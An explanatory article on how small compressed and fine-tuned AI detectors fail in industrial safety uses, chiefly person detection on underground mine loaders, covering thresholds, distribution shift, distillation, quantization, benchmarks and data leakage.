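# Failure modes of small specialized AI models in industrial safety decisions

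## What small task models do in industrial safety

A task model is a small machine-learning model trained or adapted for one narrow job, such as detecting people in front of a vehicle. Mines, energy plants and farms use them to detect people, gas leaks, fires and failing equipment, mostly from camera images and sensor readings. These models usually run on a computer inside the machine or on a server at the site, whereas the large general-purpose models behind chatbots run in data centres and handle almost any request.

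A task model outputs a number or a short list of numbers. That output protects people only if it leads to an action, such as a person looking, a buzzer sounding, or a brake engaging. A system can therefore fail even when the model works as intended. Other safeguards can also keep people safe by catching the model's mistakes.

### From the camera to the brake

Underground mines move much of their material with load-haul-dump units, low-built loaders that scoop it up and carry it through the tunnels. Their drivers often see little of the road ahead. *Vehicle collisions in underground coal mines* (2025), a safety bulletin from the New South Wales Resources Regulator in Australia, reports 30 collisions in twelve months involving these loaders and personnel transports. The loader was often carrying something large, such as a concrete bucket, that blocked the driver's view.

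Suppose a mine mounts a camera on the front of such a loader and connects it to a small computer that runs a person detector. The camera takes many pictures, or frames, each second. Software shrinks each frame to the fixed size that the detector needs. The detector returns a list of rectangles, each with a label ("person") and a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.83 can be read as a probability only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 83 of every 100 detections with this score are people.

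The software then discards every rectangle whose score falls below a set threshold, say 0.5. If a miner half hidden behind a roof support scores 0.42, the result is the same as if the detector had found nothing. Many systems also require the detection to persist over several frames and the person to be inside a danger zone around the vehicle. Any detection that remains triggers an alarm in the cab or a command to the brakes.

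A narrow task also limits which hazards a model can detect. In the four collisions that the bulletin describes in detail, the vehicles hit a stored roof support, a parked loader, an empty personnel transport and a bogged transport. None involved a person on foot. A system that detects only people would have given no warning of the roof support or the empty transport. Suppliers are widening the task. *Speedshield introduces vehicle detection for AiVA safety system* (Cassels, 2026) reports that Speedshield added vehicle detection to its camera-based pedestrian system only in November 2026.

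### Advising, warning and stopping

The loader's detector can play one of three roles, and the same error does different damage in each.

The model can advise the driver by showing the camera picture on a screen in the cab, with a box around any person it detects. The driver decides how to respond. If the model misses someone, the error matters mainly when the driver has come to trust the screen over the view through the windscreen, which is a form of overreliance.

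A small task model can raise an alarm. A buzzer interrupts the driver and calls for an immediate response, so a false detection interrupts the driver needlessly. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Vehicle interaction controls in NSW mines* (2023) records that the regulator and the state's mining industry listed nuisance alarms among the main obstacles when they met in 2022 to discuss collision technology.

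The model can also stop the machine directly, without a person confirming the detection. A false detection halts production and may leave a loader stopped where the driver of the next vehicle does not expect it. If the model misses a person, that person's only protection is the driver noticing them, and the driver may be relying on the machine to brake.

ISO's *Earth-moving machinery* (2023), the international standard for this equipment, distinguishes between the last two roles. A collision warning system alerts the operator, while a collision avoidance system slows the machine, stops it or prevents it from moving off. The standard does not include steering around an obstacle. Both systems assist the operator, who remains responsible for safe operation. Once a mine relies on the automatic stop to reduce a risk, however, the stop becomes a safety function, meaning an action that brings equipment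 to a safe state, or keeps it there, with respect to a specific hazardous event. IEC 61508, the general standard for such functions, defines four safety integrity levels for how dependable they must be.

Official approval of a detection system may not cover how well it detects people. The US Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) requires proximity detection on one class of coal-cutting machine and has approved three systems for underground coal mines. The approval means that the equipment will not ignite an explosive atmosphere. MSHA evaluates detection performance separately, as needed. It also lists 21 manufacturers of collision warning and avoidance products for surface mines and for underground metal and non-metal mines. It has not tested or approved those products, and advises each mine to try them under its own conditions.

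### Why the models are small

A loader at 10 km/h covers 2.8 metres every second, and all the processing has to finish before braking can begin. *MineVisual* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype camera node for coal mines that completes its analysis in under 330 milliseconds, in which time the loader would travel about 0.9 metres. *煤矿工业视频监控系统通用技术条件标准研究制定*, Chang and Li's proposal for a Chinese standard on coal-mine video systems, would allow up to two seconds, or 5.6 metres at the same speed. That delay is reasonable for a control room watching a conveyor belt, but far too long when a person is standing in front of a loader.

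Sending the pictures to a distant data centre would add further delay and may not work at all underground. Li and colleagues describe mine networks as often unstable and absent in some areas, which is why their model runs on the camera node.

Power is also scarce for devices away from the mains. The prototype draws its electricity from a small turbine in the mine's ventilation air. When the airflow drops, the software switches off parts of the neural network to save energy. This cut computation by 26% to 70%, and accuracy fell from 91.5% with ample power to as low as 68.6%. Such a camera could therefore miss more hazards when airflow is low, with no visible change in the equipment.

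A loader has its own engine or battery, so that shortage affects its detector less. But methane can make the air in a coal mine explosive, so manufacturers either seal the electronics in a heavy enclosure that can contain an explosion or limit the electrical energy so that no spark can ignite the gas. Both methods make it hard to use a hot, power-hungry processor, so the choice of chip matters as well as the choice of model. In a simulation of a metro platform, *Fast Person Detection Using YOLOX With AI Accelerator For Train Station Safety* (2026) compared two compact processors running the same person detector and found lower delay and better efficiency on the Hailo-8 than on the Jetson Orin Nano.

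Fixed cameras with a good cable connection can share a server at the mine. Small models are still useful there because they let one server process dozens of video feeds at once.

### How engineers make and adapt them

Four techniques come up again and again, often in combination.

Distillation trains a small "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. The student learns from all the teacher's scores (for instance, 0.7 for a person and 0.2 for a roof support), which carry more information than the label "person" alone.

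Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on data from one task or site. *A Comprehensive Dataset for Underground Miner Detection in Diverse Scenario* (2025) describes a typical case. The researchers used a walking robot to take 7,049 pictures of miners in postures likely in an emergency. They fine-tuned five existing detectors on 4,584 of the pictures and tested them on the other 2,465. The large version of the YOLO11 detector did best, but it still confused some postures, possibly because the data held too few examples of them. The training and test pictures came from the same collection, so the results show little about how well the detector would work in another mine.

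Quantization stores a model's numbers less precisely. Going from 32 bits per number to 8 cuts the memory to a quarter. Pruning removes some of the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. Li and colleagues used both. To prune, they ranked whole layers by the size of their parameters and single neurons by how strongly they responded on the training data, then dropped the lowest. Neurons with weak responses contribute little on average, but this method can also remove a neuron that responds only to a rare sight, such as a miner lying on the ground, because its average response is weak too.

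### How to measure a detector

Recall is the share of real hazards that the system detects. Precision is the share of its detections that are real hazards. With TP for correct detections, FN for missed hazards and FP for false detections:

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

On the loader, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 would detect the half-hidden miner and raise recall. The model would also mistake more roof supports and hanging jackets for people, so precision would usually fall. Chang and Li propose that video analysis in coal mines should miss at most 10% of events (a recall of at least 90%), with a false alarm rate of at most 5%. That may be good enough for a control room with other safeguards behind it, but not for an automatic stop that would fail for one person in ten.

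Researchers prefer average precision because it does not depend on one threshold. Evaluators compute it by lowering the threshold step by step, plotting precision against recall at each step and taking the area under the curve. A perfect detector scores 1. A predicted rectangle counts as correct if the area it shares with the true rectangle, divided by the total area the two cover, reaches a set minimum. For AP50, that minimum is 0.5. This is lenient, since a rectangle of the right size just passes when it is shifted sideways by a third of its width.

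AP50 is useful for comparing models, but it does not give the recall at the single threshold the loader uses. It also gives a miner three metres away the same weight as one forty metres away.

### When the site differs from the training data

All these figures describe performance on a particular test set. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. In this example, the input x is a camera frame, and the correct answer y is whether a person is in the danger zone. Distribution shift can take three forms.

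The distribution of inputs, p(x), can change while the correct answer for any given picture stays the same. For example, a mine might start spraying water to hold down dust, creating mist that scatters the light from headlamps. The detector should still label a miner in the mist as a miner, but it wasn't trained on such pictures.

The frequency of the hazard, written p(y), can change. Developers often stage their training pictures, so that perhaps one frame in ten shows a person in the danger zone. On a real haulage road the figure might be one in 10,000. A detector that has a recall of 95% and wrongly flags one clear frame in a thousand has a precision of 99% on the staged data. If both rates carry over to the mine, then in a million frames from the road it correctly flags 95 of the 100 frames with people and wrongly flags about 1,000 others, so its precision drops to about 9%. The driver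 hears about ten false alarms for every real one, even though the model's ability to tell people from background hasn't changed.

The correct answer for the same input can change, which is a change in p(y|x). Suppose the mine buys heavier loaders that take longer to brake, and extends the danger zone from five metres to eight. A frame with a miner at six metres used to count as clear and now counts as a hazard. This change isn't visible in the frame, so someone has to update the labels or the zone setting.

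### How widely industry uses them

Public statistics cover mines, cameras or survey answers, but rarely the detectors themselves. The clearest accounts come from Chinese coal mines. 华阳新材料集团's *智能“工友”当上安全“哨兵”丨巷道“AI”眼* (2026), the operator's own description of its No. 2 mine, lists 134 cameras, four servers that run the models and 16 types of model, for tasks such as spotting missing helmets and people who enter restricted areas. On 3 June 2026 the system flagged an object on a conveyor belt, the control room telephoned the crew leader, and workers removed the object before it could tear the belt. The company also reports more than 109,000 automatically identified anomalies in 2025, or roughly 300 a day. This count shows that the system is heavily used but not how accurate it is, because it does not separate real hazards from false alarms and cannot include hazards the system missed.

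Li Lujie, the manager of the Xinglongzhuang mine in Shandong, says in 新浪网's *AI+煤矿，一线大家谈* (2026) that the mine has 512 AI video feeds across 14 areas of work. They draw on a large mining model that the parent company operates. Nationally, the news site 人民网 (2026) cites an industry association's count of 1,066 "intelligent" coal mines at the end of 2025, with over 65% of capacity. The label covers many kinds of automation, so the count is only a rough guide to how widely mines use AI.

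Regulation will increase the number of these models in use. China's mine safety regulator has ordered all producing underground coal mines, and those in a late stage of construction, to install AI video systems that count people at their entrances by the end of June 2027, according to 法治日报's *推进矿山安全治理模式向事前预防转型* (2026). The systems are meant to expose illegal work, such as miners going underground without a tracking card. The count must be at least 95% accurate, and the system must raise an alarm when its count differs from the tracking system's by more than ten people. In a mine with 400 people underground, a 5% error in one direction would meet the accuracy requirement but amount to 20 people, twice the alarm limit. But the regulator lets each mine tune its model and set sensible alarm values, as 法治日报 notes.

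In the United States, the National Safety Council's *NSC, Wolters Kluwer Enablon Report Finds Adoption of AI Growing Rapidly* (2026) reports a survey of 1,053 professionals in safety, operations and risk management. Twenty percent said they used AI extensively in their safety programmes, 62% reported moderate or limited use, and 65% named overreliance as a key risk. The survey covers reporting and analytics software as well as detectors, so the share with a camera on a vehicle must be smaller.

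Despite these figures, mine regulators have been cautious. In 2023 the New South Wales regulator wrote that no proximity or collision system then in use in the state's mines could reliably distinguish hazardous situations from spurious ones, and it warned against treating the technology as a "silver bullet". It also noted a successful installation at BHP's Broadmeadow underground coal mine. Its 2025 bulletin recommends layers of defence, starting with road design and vehicle separation and ending with technology that helps drivers avoid collisions.

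### Where failure can enter

On the loader, the weak points run from the training data to the brakes:

- **Training data:** the pictures lack a posture, a type of clothing or a kind of lighting that occurs in the mine.
- **Compression:** distillation, pruning or quantization removes the ability to recognize rare cases.
- **Camera:** mud, dust, a knocked bracket or the load itself blocks the view.
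- **Site conditions:** the inputs, the frequency of hazards or the meaning of a picture shifts after installation.
- **Score and threshold:** a real person scores just below the cut-off, or the score no longer matches the chance of being right.
- **Timing:** the result arrives after the loader has used up its braking distance.
- **Driver:** the alarm comes too often to hold attention, or its silence passes for an all-clear.
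- **Stop command:** the signal never reaches the brakes, or the brakes do not respond.

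## How distillation, fine-tuning and compression change a model's errors

Suppose the mine with the loader starts with a large detector that works well in many tunnels but is too big for the loader's computer. Engineers might distil it into a smaller detector, fine-tune that on the mine's own pictures, and then prune and quantize it. After each step they usually check one accuracy figure on pictures much like the training pictures, but two models with the same figure can miss different people.

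### Distillation

For each class, a model's last layer produces a raw number called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities, and distillation adds a temperature T:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose the teacher's logits for one part of a frame are 5 for "person", 2 for "roof support" and 0 for "background". At T = 1 the probabilities are 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006, so the student learns little more than the label "person". At T = 4 they are 0.57, 0.27 and 0.16, so the student also learns that this person looks more like a roof support than like background.

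Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean set out the method in 2015. In its usual form, training minimizes this loss:

L = CE(y, p_s) + λ T² KL(p_t ‖ p_s)

The first term, cross-entropy, penalizes differences between the student's probabilities p_s and the true label y. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ p_t log(p_t / p_s), penalizes differences between the student's probabilities and the teacher's probabilities p_t, both computed at temperature T. The weight λ sets how much the teacher influences training. A higher temperature shrinks the second term's effect on training by roughly T², so the term is multiplied by T² to compensate.

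Training averages the loss L over only the pictures in the distillation set. If the teacher learned to detect people in mist, but the mine distils it on pictures of clear tunnels, the loss does not penalize a student that fails in mist. The student may still work in mist, but only if what it learned from clear pictures carries over.

Experiments on images support this. *Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation* (2025) reports that a robust teacher improves its student overall, but the student still does poorly on groups missing from its training data. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) summarizes a benchmark of more than thirty distillation methods, all of which performed substantially worse under distribution shift.

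In one test on language models, much of a small student's weakness on unfamiliar questions came from its training data rather than its size. Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, distilled a student of about 71 million parameters to answer questions about a passage of text. After ordinary distillation, it scored 70.6 out of 100 on questions from the same collection as its training data, 39.5 on questions about news articles and 28.2 on a third collection. They then added paraphrases of every training example and distilled another student of the same size, which scored 54.4 and 51.9 on the two unfamiliar collections.

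However, the variety lowered the score on the familiar collection to 51.5. On a different task, judging whether a review is positive, paraphrases reduced a larger student's accuracy even on unfamiliar Yelp reviews, from 84.7% to 77.8%.

Small students can also be competitive with much larger teachers. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) trained students to flag harmful prompts sent to chatbots, so "safety" in the title does not refer to machinery. An 8-billion-parameter teacher labelled roughly 97,000 prompts, and the neural-network students trained on those labels had between 4 million and 500 million parameters.

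A student model with 66 million parameters scored 0.618 on prompts with deliberately hostile phrasing, and the teacher scored 0.588, where 1 is perfect. The error margins overlap, so the two performed about equally. The largest student raised false alarms on 23 of 600 harmless prompts and the teacher on 29, a difference also within the margins, but that student caught slightly fewer of the harmful prompts (70.8% against 73.6%). The smaller students raised far more false alarms than the teacher, with 62 from the 66-million-parameter model and about 124 from one with 22 million.

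Their training data helps to explain the good results. It came from 24 public datasets and already included many hostile prompts. The researchers also gave extra weight to rare categories of harm. Removing that weighting from one of the smallest students, without changing its size, cut the share of harmful prompts it caught from 48.7% to 26.0% and its score on self-harm, the rarest category, from 0.57 to 0.20. A mine that distils a person detector can expect a similar problem with miners lying on the ground, who will appear in very few of its training pictures.

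A distilled student model also learns its teacher model's mistakes. The teacher model used by Cruz Filho and colleagues often failed to flag personal information, so they corrected the labels on 1,711 prompts before training the student.

### Fine-tuning

A detector has layers that extract features, such as edges, outlines and body shapes, and a final part, the head, that turns features into labels and rectangles. Engineers who fine-tune a detector for new classes often replace the head with an untrained one. In 2022 Ananya Kumar and colleagues explained why this can make a model worse on inputs unlike the new training pictures. The untrained head makes large errors at first, and training reduces them partly by changing the features. The features change most for inputs like the new pictures and much less for others. The head adapts to the changed features, so it fits the features of other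 inputs poorly. Their remedy was to train the head first, with the features fixed, and then train the whole model.

If the loader's model is fine-tuned on pictures from a single mine, every miner in them might wear the same reflective vest. Fine-tuning could then strengthen the features that respond to the vest and weaken those that respond to a body's outline. Accuracy at that mine would rise, and nobody would notice the change until a contractor arrived in different clothing.

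Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Losing the name before the box*, measured this kind of damage in object detectors. They fine-tuned four detectors that already worked on everyday pictures, using small specialized collections of 247 pictures each (185 for training and 62 for testing). They then counted how many objects each detector still found in the everyday pictures, whatever name it gave them. An object counted as found if at least one of the detector's 300 top-ranked regions overlapped it enough.

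Accuracy on the specialized pictures rose, but all four detectors covered fewer of the 21,861 everyday objects outside the new list of classes. At the lenient overlap threshold of 0.5, the drop in coverage ranged from 1.3 percentage points for RF-DETR on one collection to 20 points for OWLv2. At a threshold of 0.7, OWLv2's coverage fell from 90.1% to 37.8%.

Fine-tuning also reduced the detectors' coverage of objects they had just learned to name. After the detector Faster R-CNN was fine-tuned on tabletop objects, its coverage of those same classes in the everyday pictures fell from 84.0% to 71.6% at the stricter overlap. The loss could therefore matter even for a system that reports only people and ignores objects such as roof supports. If a company fine-tunes a person detector at one mine and copies it to another, the detector could miss people at the second mine.

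A detector's accuracy on the specialized pictures does not show how well it covers everyday objects. Bui and colleagues produced two versions of the detector YOLOX with identical accuracy on the specialized pictures, but one covered 72.5% of the everyday objects and the other 61.1%. When they compared pairs of YOLOX versions, the more accurate one had better coverage in only 12% to 21% of cases.

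Two measures limited the damage. Training only two of OWLv2's image-processing layers kept its coverage at 97.7%, close to the original 98.0%. The other measure, which needs no further training, is to average each of the model's parameters before and after fine-tuning, giving the old value a weight of one quarter. This raised coverage in every case tested and lowered accuracy on the specialized pictures by at most 2.5 points.

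These losses may not be the same size in mines. The underground dataset described earlier had 4,584 training pictures, about 25 times as many as Bui and colleagues used, and fine-tuning on a larger and more varied set may do less harm. The next section compares how fine-tuned detectors and general ones with no site training perform in real tunnels.

### Pruning and quantization

Quantization replaces each parameter w with the nearest multiple of a step s. The chip stores the whole number q = round(w / s) and computes with s × q, so each parameter is off by at most s / 2. If a layer's parameters lie between −1 and 1, 8 bits give 256 levels and a step of about 0.008, while 4 bits give 16 levels and a step of about 0.13.

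These errors pass through the network and slightly raise or lower the final scores. With a threshold of 0.5, a half-hidden miner who used to score 0.52 may now be missed, while a miner in full view who used to score 0.95 will still be detected. Miners in rare postures often score close to the threshold because the model was trained on few examples of them, so the same small errors are more likely to make the model miss them. Pruning can affect these cases even more when it removes neurons whose average response is weak.

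After compression, a small drop in overall recall can hide a much larger drop for rare cases. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 people, of whom 100 are lying down or crouching. The original model detects 9,500 people, including 80 of those 100. The compressed model detects 9,470, including 50 of the 100. Overall recall falls from 95.0% to 94.7%, which most engineers would accept, but recall for people lying down or crouching falls from 80% to 50%.

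Sara Hooker and colleagues found in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) that compression reduces accuracy far more for some subgroups than for others.

Distribution shift can expose a similar hidden loss. In *Recti-Q*, Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) quantized image classifiers and tested them on clean and artificially damaged images. The table gives the accuracy of one classifier, DeiT-Small. The last column shows its average accuracy under four kinds of severe damage: low contrast and three types of noise.

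| Bits per parameter | Clean pictures | Damaged pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 79.9% | 34.0% |
| 4 | 78.9% | 29.5% |
| 3 | 73.6% | 12.1% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 0.2% |

Storing the model at 4 bits lowers its accuracy by one point on clean pictures and 4.5 points on damaged ones. At 3 bits, accuracy on clean pictures might still pass a quick check, but accuracy on damaged pictures falls by almost two thirds. Damage to the pictures has a larger effect than 4-bit storage, lowering the unquantized model's accuracy by 46 points.

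Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues mainly reported the worst cases, so typical losses at 4 bits are probably smaller. They also tested an older type of network, ResNet50, which lost only 0.15 points under one kind of noise. This is weak evidence of resilience because their method shrank the network only from 97.8 to 91.0 megabytes.

The repair method Recti-Q adds a small trainable correction just before the output and leaves the quantized model unchanged. Trained only on clean images, it recovered 2.7 of the 5.6 points that DeiT-Small had lost at low contrast. For each of the three types of noise, it recovered less than half a point of a loss of about four points. At 2 bits it recovered almost nothing, because the information it would have corrected was already lost.

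### Tests on language models

The broadest comparison of compression methods, *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), concerns language models. It applied pruning, quantization and distillation to two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, for a total of 17 method-model pairs. For each pair, it measured how much general ability and safety the compressed model kept. As with Cruz Filho and colleagues, safety concerns text: refusing harmful requests, resisting attempts to bypass those refusals, and not refusing harmless requests.

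The rank correlation between how much ability and how much safety the models kept was −0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 would mean that the models that kept the most ability also kept the most safety. One distilled model kept 92% of its score on factual knowledge but only 72% of its safety score. Seventeen pairs are too few to rule out a modest relationship, but an engineer could not have predicted one figure from the other.

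Another result from the same study is more relevant to a camera in a mine. Robustness, meaning performance on noisy or unfamiliar text, correlated strongly with the ability a model retained after compression. The study therefore gives no reason to think that compression generally preserves ordinary performance while ruining performance under distribution shift. It does show that a property can deteriorate unnoticed if nobody measures it during compression.

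Pruning software decides which parameters to keep by running sample inputs through the model, so the choice of sample also affects how well the pruned model performs. An 8-billion-parameter model solved 76.8% of a set of school mathematics problems before pruning, and 36.9% after pruning with general web text as the sample. When von Rad and colleagues removed the same share of parameters using reasoning problems as the sample, it solved 55%. For a person detector, the equivalent would be a sample that includes miners who are lying down, crouching or half hidden.

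Rai, Kothari and colleagues (2025), in *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent*, asked whether a small model reaches its answers in the same way as a large one. They compared three sizes of the language model Llama-2 on two tasks, including deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and estimated which three words most influenced each model's answer. Two models that share one of their three words have an overlap of 0.2. The overlap between the 70-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions was about 0.18 to 0.19 by one estimation method and 0.26 to 0.34 by another. Vision models of different sizes also relied on different parts of the same image, with an overlap of at most 0.21.

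This result supports only limited conclusions. Meta, the developer of Llama-2, trained each size separately and did not distill the small models from the large one. Two models of equal size might also disagree after separate training, a comparison Rai and colleagues did not include. Their methods for estimating influence are also known to be unstable. Even so, a mine that has tested a large detector cannot assume that the findings apply to the small version in the same product range. A later section discusses whether the small version's confidence scores mean the same thing as the large version's.

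### Guidance in ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) is the international technical report on using AI in safety functions, and the Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted it in India. Clause 10.3.3, on compression, describes quantization, pruning and distillation as techniques with "secondary benefits" for reliability, and calls for careful analysis of the risk that they will reduce performance. It sets no limit on the performance loss and does not prescribe a test for rare cases.

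According to the clause, a smaller network is easier to interpret and verify, but it is still too large for anyone to trace what each parameter contributes to a safety requirement. A student as simple as a linear model can also make its teacher's decisions easier to explain. Both advantages help an assessor, but a person detector that works on camera images is unlikely to be that simple.

The clause also presents distillation as protection against adversarial attacks, which are inputs altered to fool a model. Training on a teacher's probabilities is supposed to make the student's output less sensitive to small changes in the input. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had already shown in 2016 that better-designed attacks defeat this defence. Even if it worked, protection against deliberate tampering would be little evidence that a model can handle dust or mist.

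Its clause on pruning describes running clean inputs through the network, removing neurons that respond weakly, and testing again, to remove hidden behaviour that an attacker may have planted through the training data. This advice needs care because, like Li and colleagues' pruning method, the procedure can also remove neurons that respond to rare sights. The retest will reveal that loss only if its pictures include those sights.

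### Separating size from data

A student model trained on images from one mine is smaller than its teacher, and its training data is less varied. Either difference could explain why it fails to detect a person. Experiments that change only the model's size or only its training data can help show which is responsible.

*Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection* (Karimov, Imani and Kazakov, 2025) compared five sizes of the detector YOLO12 on the same everyday pictures, with and without added noise. The score was average precision over a range of overlap requirements, a stricter measure than AP50. At 32 bits, moderate noise cut the smallest model's score by 59%, from 0.40 to 0.16, and the largest model's by 27%, from 0.55 to 0.40. Reducing precision to 8 bits affected scores less than model size did. With the same noise, the largest model still scored 0.34 at 8 bits,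 about twice the smallest model's score at 32 bits.

This matters underground because cameras produce more noise in poor light. However, Karimov and colleagues added their noise artificially and did not test dust or water on the lens.

In the same study, 16-bit versions ran slightly faster than 8-bit versions on the graphics card tested, at every model size, and lost almost no accuracy. Using 16 bits may not be possible on a low-power chip designed for 8-bit arithmetic. Where 8 bits are necessary, small models lose more accuracy on clean pictures than large ones do. The smallest lost 18% of its score and the largest lost 6%.

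Sensitivity to noise therefore depends largely on a model's size, and very coarse quantization makes it worse. Bui and colleagues' detectors, however, stopped finding some objects because of narrow training. Fine-tuning left their number of parameters the same, apart from a new head, so size doesn't explain the loss. Narrow training also caused much of the weakness of Kannangara and Dutta's student model, which improved without getting larger.

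A small model can miss rare cases because of its size or because its training pictures lack variety. To find out which, the mine can train a larger model on the same pictures and test both on frames of people in unusual postures. If the larger model misses the same people, a more powerful computer on the loader won't help, and the mine needs more varied pictures.

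## Detecting people and equipment in mines

Pictures taken in mines are often dark, dusty or partly blocked. In published tests, small fine-tuned detectors find roughly 80% to 90% of the people and objects in such pictures. But nearly all of these tests used pictures from the same collections as the training pictures, rather than from another mine.

### How conditions underground degrade a picture

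Darkness makes a picture noisy. The number of photons that reach a pixel varies at random by about the square root of its average, so a pixel that collects 10,000 varies by about 1% and one that collects 100 varies by about 10%. Amplifying a weak signal also amplifies the noise, and a longer exposure causes blur.

Blur matters most for people who are far away. Suppose the loader's camera takes pictures 640 pixels wide with a focal length of 600 pixels, and the loader turns at 20 degrees per second while the shutter is open for a thirtieth of a second. The scene smears sideways by about 7 pixels. A miner 5 metres away is about 60 pixels wide and remains easy to recognize. At 30 metres the same miner is only about 10 pixels wide, so the smear is most of the miner's width.

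A cap lamp shining into the lens causes glare. The affected pixels reach their maximum value, and no software can recover the detail they would have recorded. The camera may also shorten its exposure to compensate, which leaves the rest of the tunnel darker.

Dust and mist scatter light. In a common model, the brightness I of a pixel is

I = J e^(−βd) + A (1 − e^(−βd))

where J is the object's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the haze, d is the distance and β measures how strongly the air scatters light. If β is 0.1 per metre, a miner keeps 61% of the original contrast at 5 metres and only 14% at 20 metres. A headlamp mounted beside the camera makes this worse, because its light crosses the dust twice and brightens the dust nearest the lens.

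Finally, roof supports, machines and the edge of the frame can hide part of a person.

All these effects weaken the outlines and textures that raise a detector's score, so they mostly cause missed detections. *YOLO-SCC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows its coal-mine person detector missing a miner washed out by strong light, a tiny figure in dust, and a miner who blends into a dark roadway. Glare can also cause false detections. *Lightweight Safety Helmet Wearing Detection Algorithm Based on GSA-YOLO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses pictures taken inside a power station's water tank, where headlamps and torches were the only light. Reflective strips on work clothes and reflections from the ground led the standard detector YOLOv8n to report objects that weren't there.

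### Fine-tuned and general detectors in the same tunnels

Training a detector on pictures from the site makes a large difference underground. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Open-Vocabulary and Fine-Tuned Object Detectors* (Essien and Frimpong, 2026) compared eight detectors on 31,396 pictures from drilling sites in underground coal mines. Four were small detectors from the YOLO family, fine-tuned on 25,117 of the pictures. The other four were "zero-shot" models, which look for whatever a text prompt names and were not trained on the mine pictures. The prompts were "person", "worker", "miner" and "coal miner".

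The main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On 3,139 test pictures showing 3,408 miners, the fine-tuned detectors scored between 0.84 and 0.87 and the zero-shot models between 0.32 and 0.55. YOLOv8s had the highest recall, 87.9%, so it missed about 410 miners. Grounding DINO, the best zero-shot model, missed about half of the miners.

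Grounding DINO has 172 million parameters, about 15 times as many as YOLOv8s, but its size did not make up for its lack of site training. It also took 425 milliseconds to process each picture on part of a data-centre processor. A loader moving at 10 km/h travels 1.2 metres in that time. All four zero-shot models date from 2022 to 2024, so newer general models may do better.

Essien and Frimpong also broke recall down by image condition and by how large the miner appeared in the image. The table gives the lowest and highest recall in each group of four detectors.

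| Condition or size | Fine-tuned | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Bright picture | 71–80% | 48–63% |
| Medium brightness | 84–90% | 21–45% |
| Dark picture | 93–95% | 30–54% |
| Blurred | 89–93% | 31–48% |
| Sharp | 84–88% | 30–53% |
| Miner partly hidden | 87–92% | 19–39% |
| Miner fully visible | 86–89% | 39–60% |
| Small in the picture | 82–86% | 17–39% |
| Medium | 91–94% | 33–61% |
| Large | 88–91% | 41–51% |

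The fine-tuned detectors did best in dark pictures and worst in bright ones. Each also found a slightly higher share of the miners who were partly hidden or in blurred pictures than of the other miners. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the physics of the image.

One possible reason is that dark, cluttered scenes were common in the training pictures. Another is that the conditions overlap. A miner half hidden behind a drill rig may also be close to the camera, which makes the miner large and easy to find. A bright picture may also contain glare. Essien and Frimpong do not attribute the differences to any single cause. If brightness itself is responsible, installing better lighting in a mine could make its detector worse until someone retrains it.

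The percentages for the fine-tuned detectors call for some caution. The three size groups each contain a third of the miners in the test, so their average recall should equal the overall recall. For YOLO26s, the average is 90.5% but the overall recall is 86.6%, probably because the breakdown used a lower score threshold than the main results did.

Some of the errors would matter less in practice than they do in the scores. If a rectangle overlaps a miner too little, the evaluation counts both a false detection and a missed miner, although the driver would still get a warning. This may be common, because many rectangles fit loosely. YOLO26s has an average precision of 0.91 when the required overlap is 0.5, but 0.46 when averaged over required overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95.

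The test has a more serious gap in measuring false alarms. Essien and Frimpong removed the 39,552 pictures with no labelled miner from the original collection of 70,948. They therefore measured the detectors' precision of 84% to 87% only on pictures with someone in them, whereas a loader's camera mostly records empty tunnel. The test doesn't show how often the detectors would mistake a hanging jacket for a person when no one is there. Running them on the discarded pictures would be an easy way to find out.

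All the pictures also come from one kind of workplace, with similar drilling equipment. The 88% recall is per picture, so it does not measure the chance of detecting a person the loader is approaching. The detector processes many frames of that person and may fail in all of them for the same reason.

### Leakage between training and test frames

Many mine image datasets come from video, and neighbouring frames are almost identical. At 25 frames per second, a loader driving at 10 km/h moves 11 centimetres between frames.

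Suppose researchers assign each frame at random, 80% to training and 20% to testing. For a given test frame, the chance that both neighboring frames are also in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The other 96% of test frames have a near-copy in the training set, with the same miner in the same vest against the same wall. This data leakage inflates the test score because a detector that has merely memorized the training frames will also do well on their near-copies.

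Keeping only one frame per second reduces the problem when the camera is on a moving vehicle. It helps less with a fixed camera, where the background never changes and a worker may stand in one place for minutes.

The remedy is to keep each whole recording in one part of the data. Essien and Frimpong did this by using file numbers and original file paths to reconstruct groups of related pictures. They identified 244 groups containing miners and report that no group appears in more than one part. The three parts match an 80:10:10 division to within a single picture, which is surprising because the groups were kept whole and average 129 pictures each. Essien and Frimpong don't explain how they achieved this. Any remaining leakage would have helped only the fine-tuned detectors, because the zero-shot models never trained on the pictures.

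Song, Dai and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of split in *Spectral-DETR*. They built their own collection of 3,081 pictures from cameras on underground vehicles, with 14 classes including people, mine cars, signs and generators. They split it by recording sequence before choosing frames. Their detector reached an AP50 of 0.917, averaged over the classes, and the small detector YOLOv9s reached 0.898. The average weights people and generators equally, and the test set has only 309 pictures, so the two-point difference is weak evidence that one detector is better.

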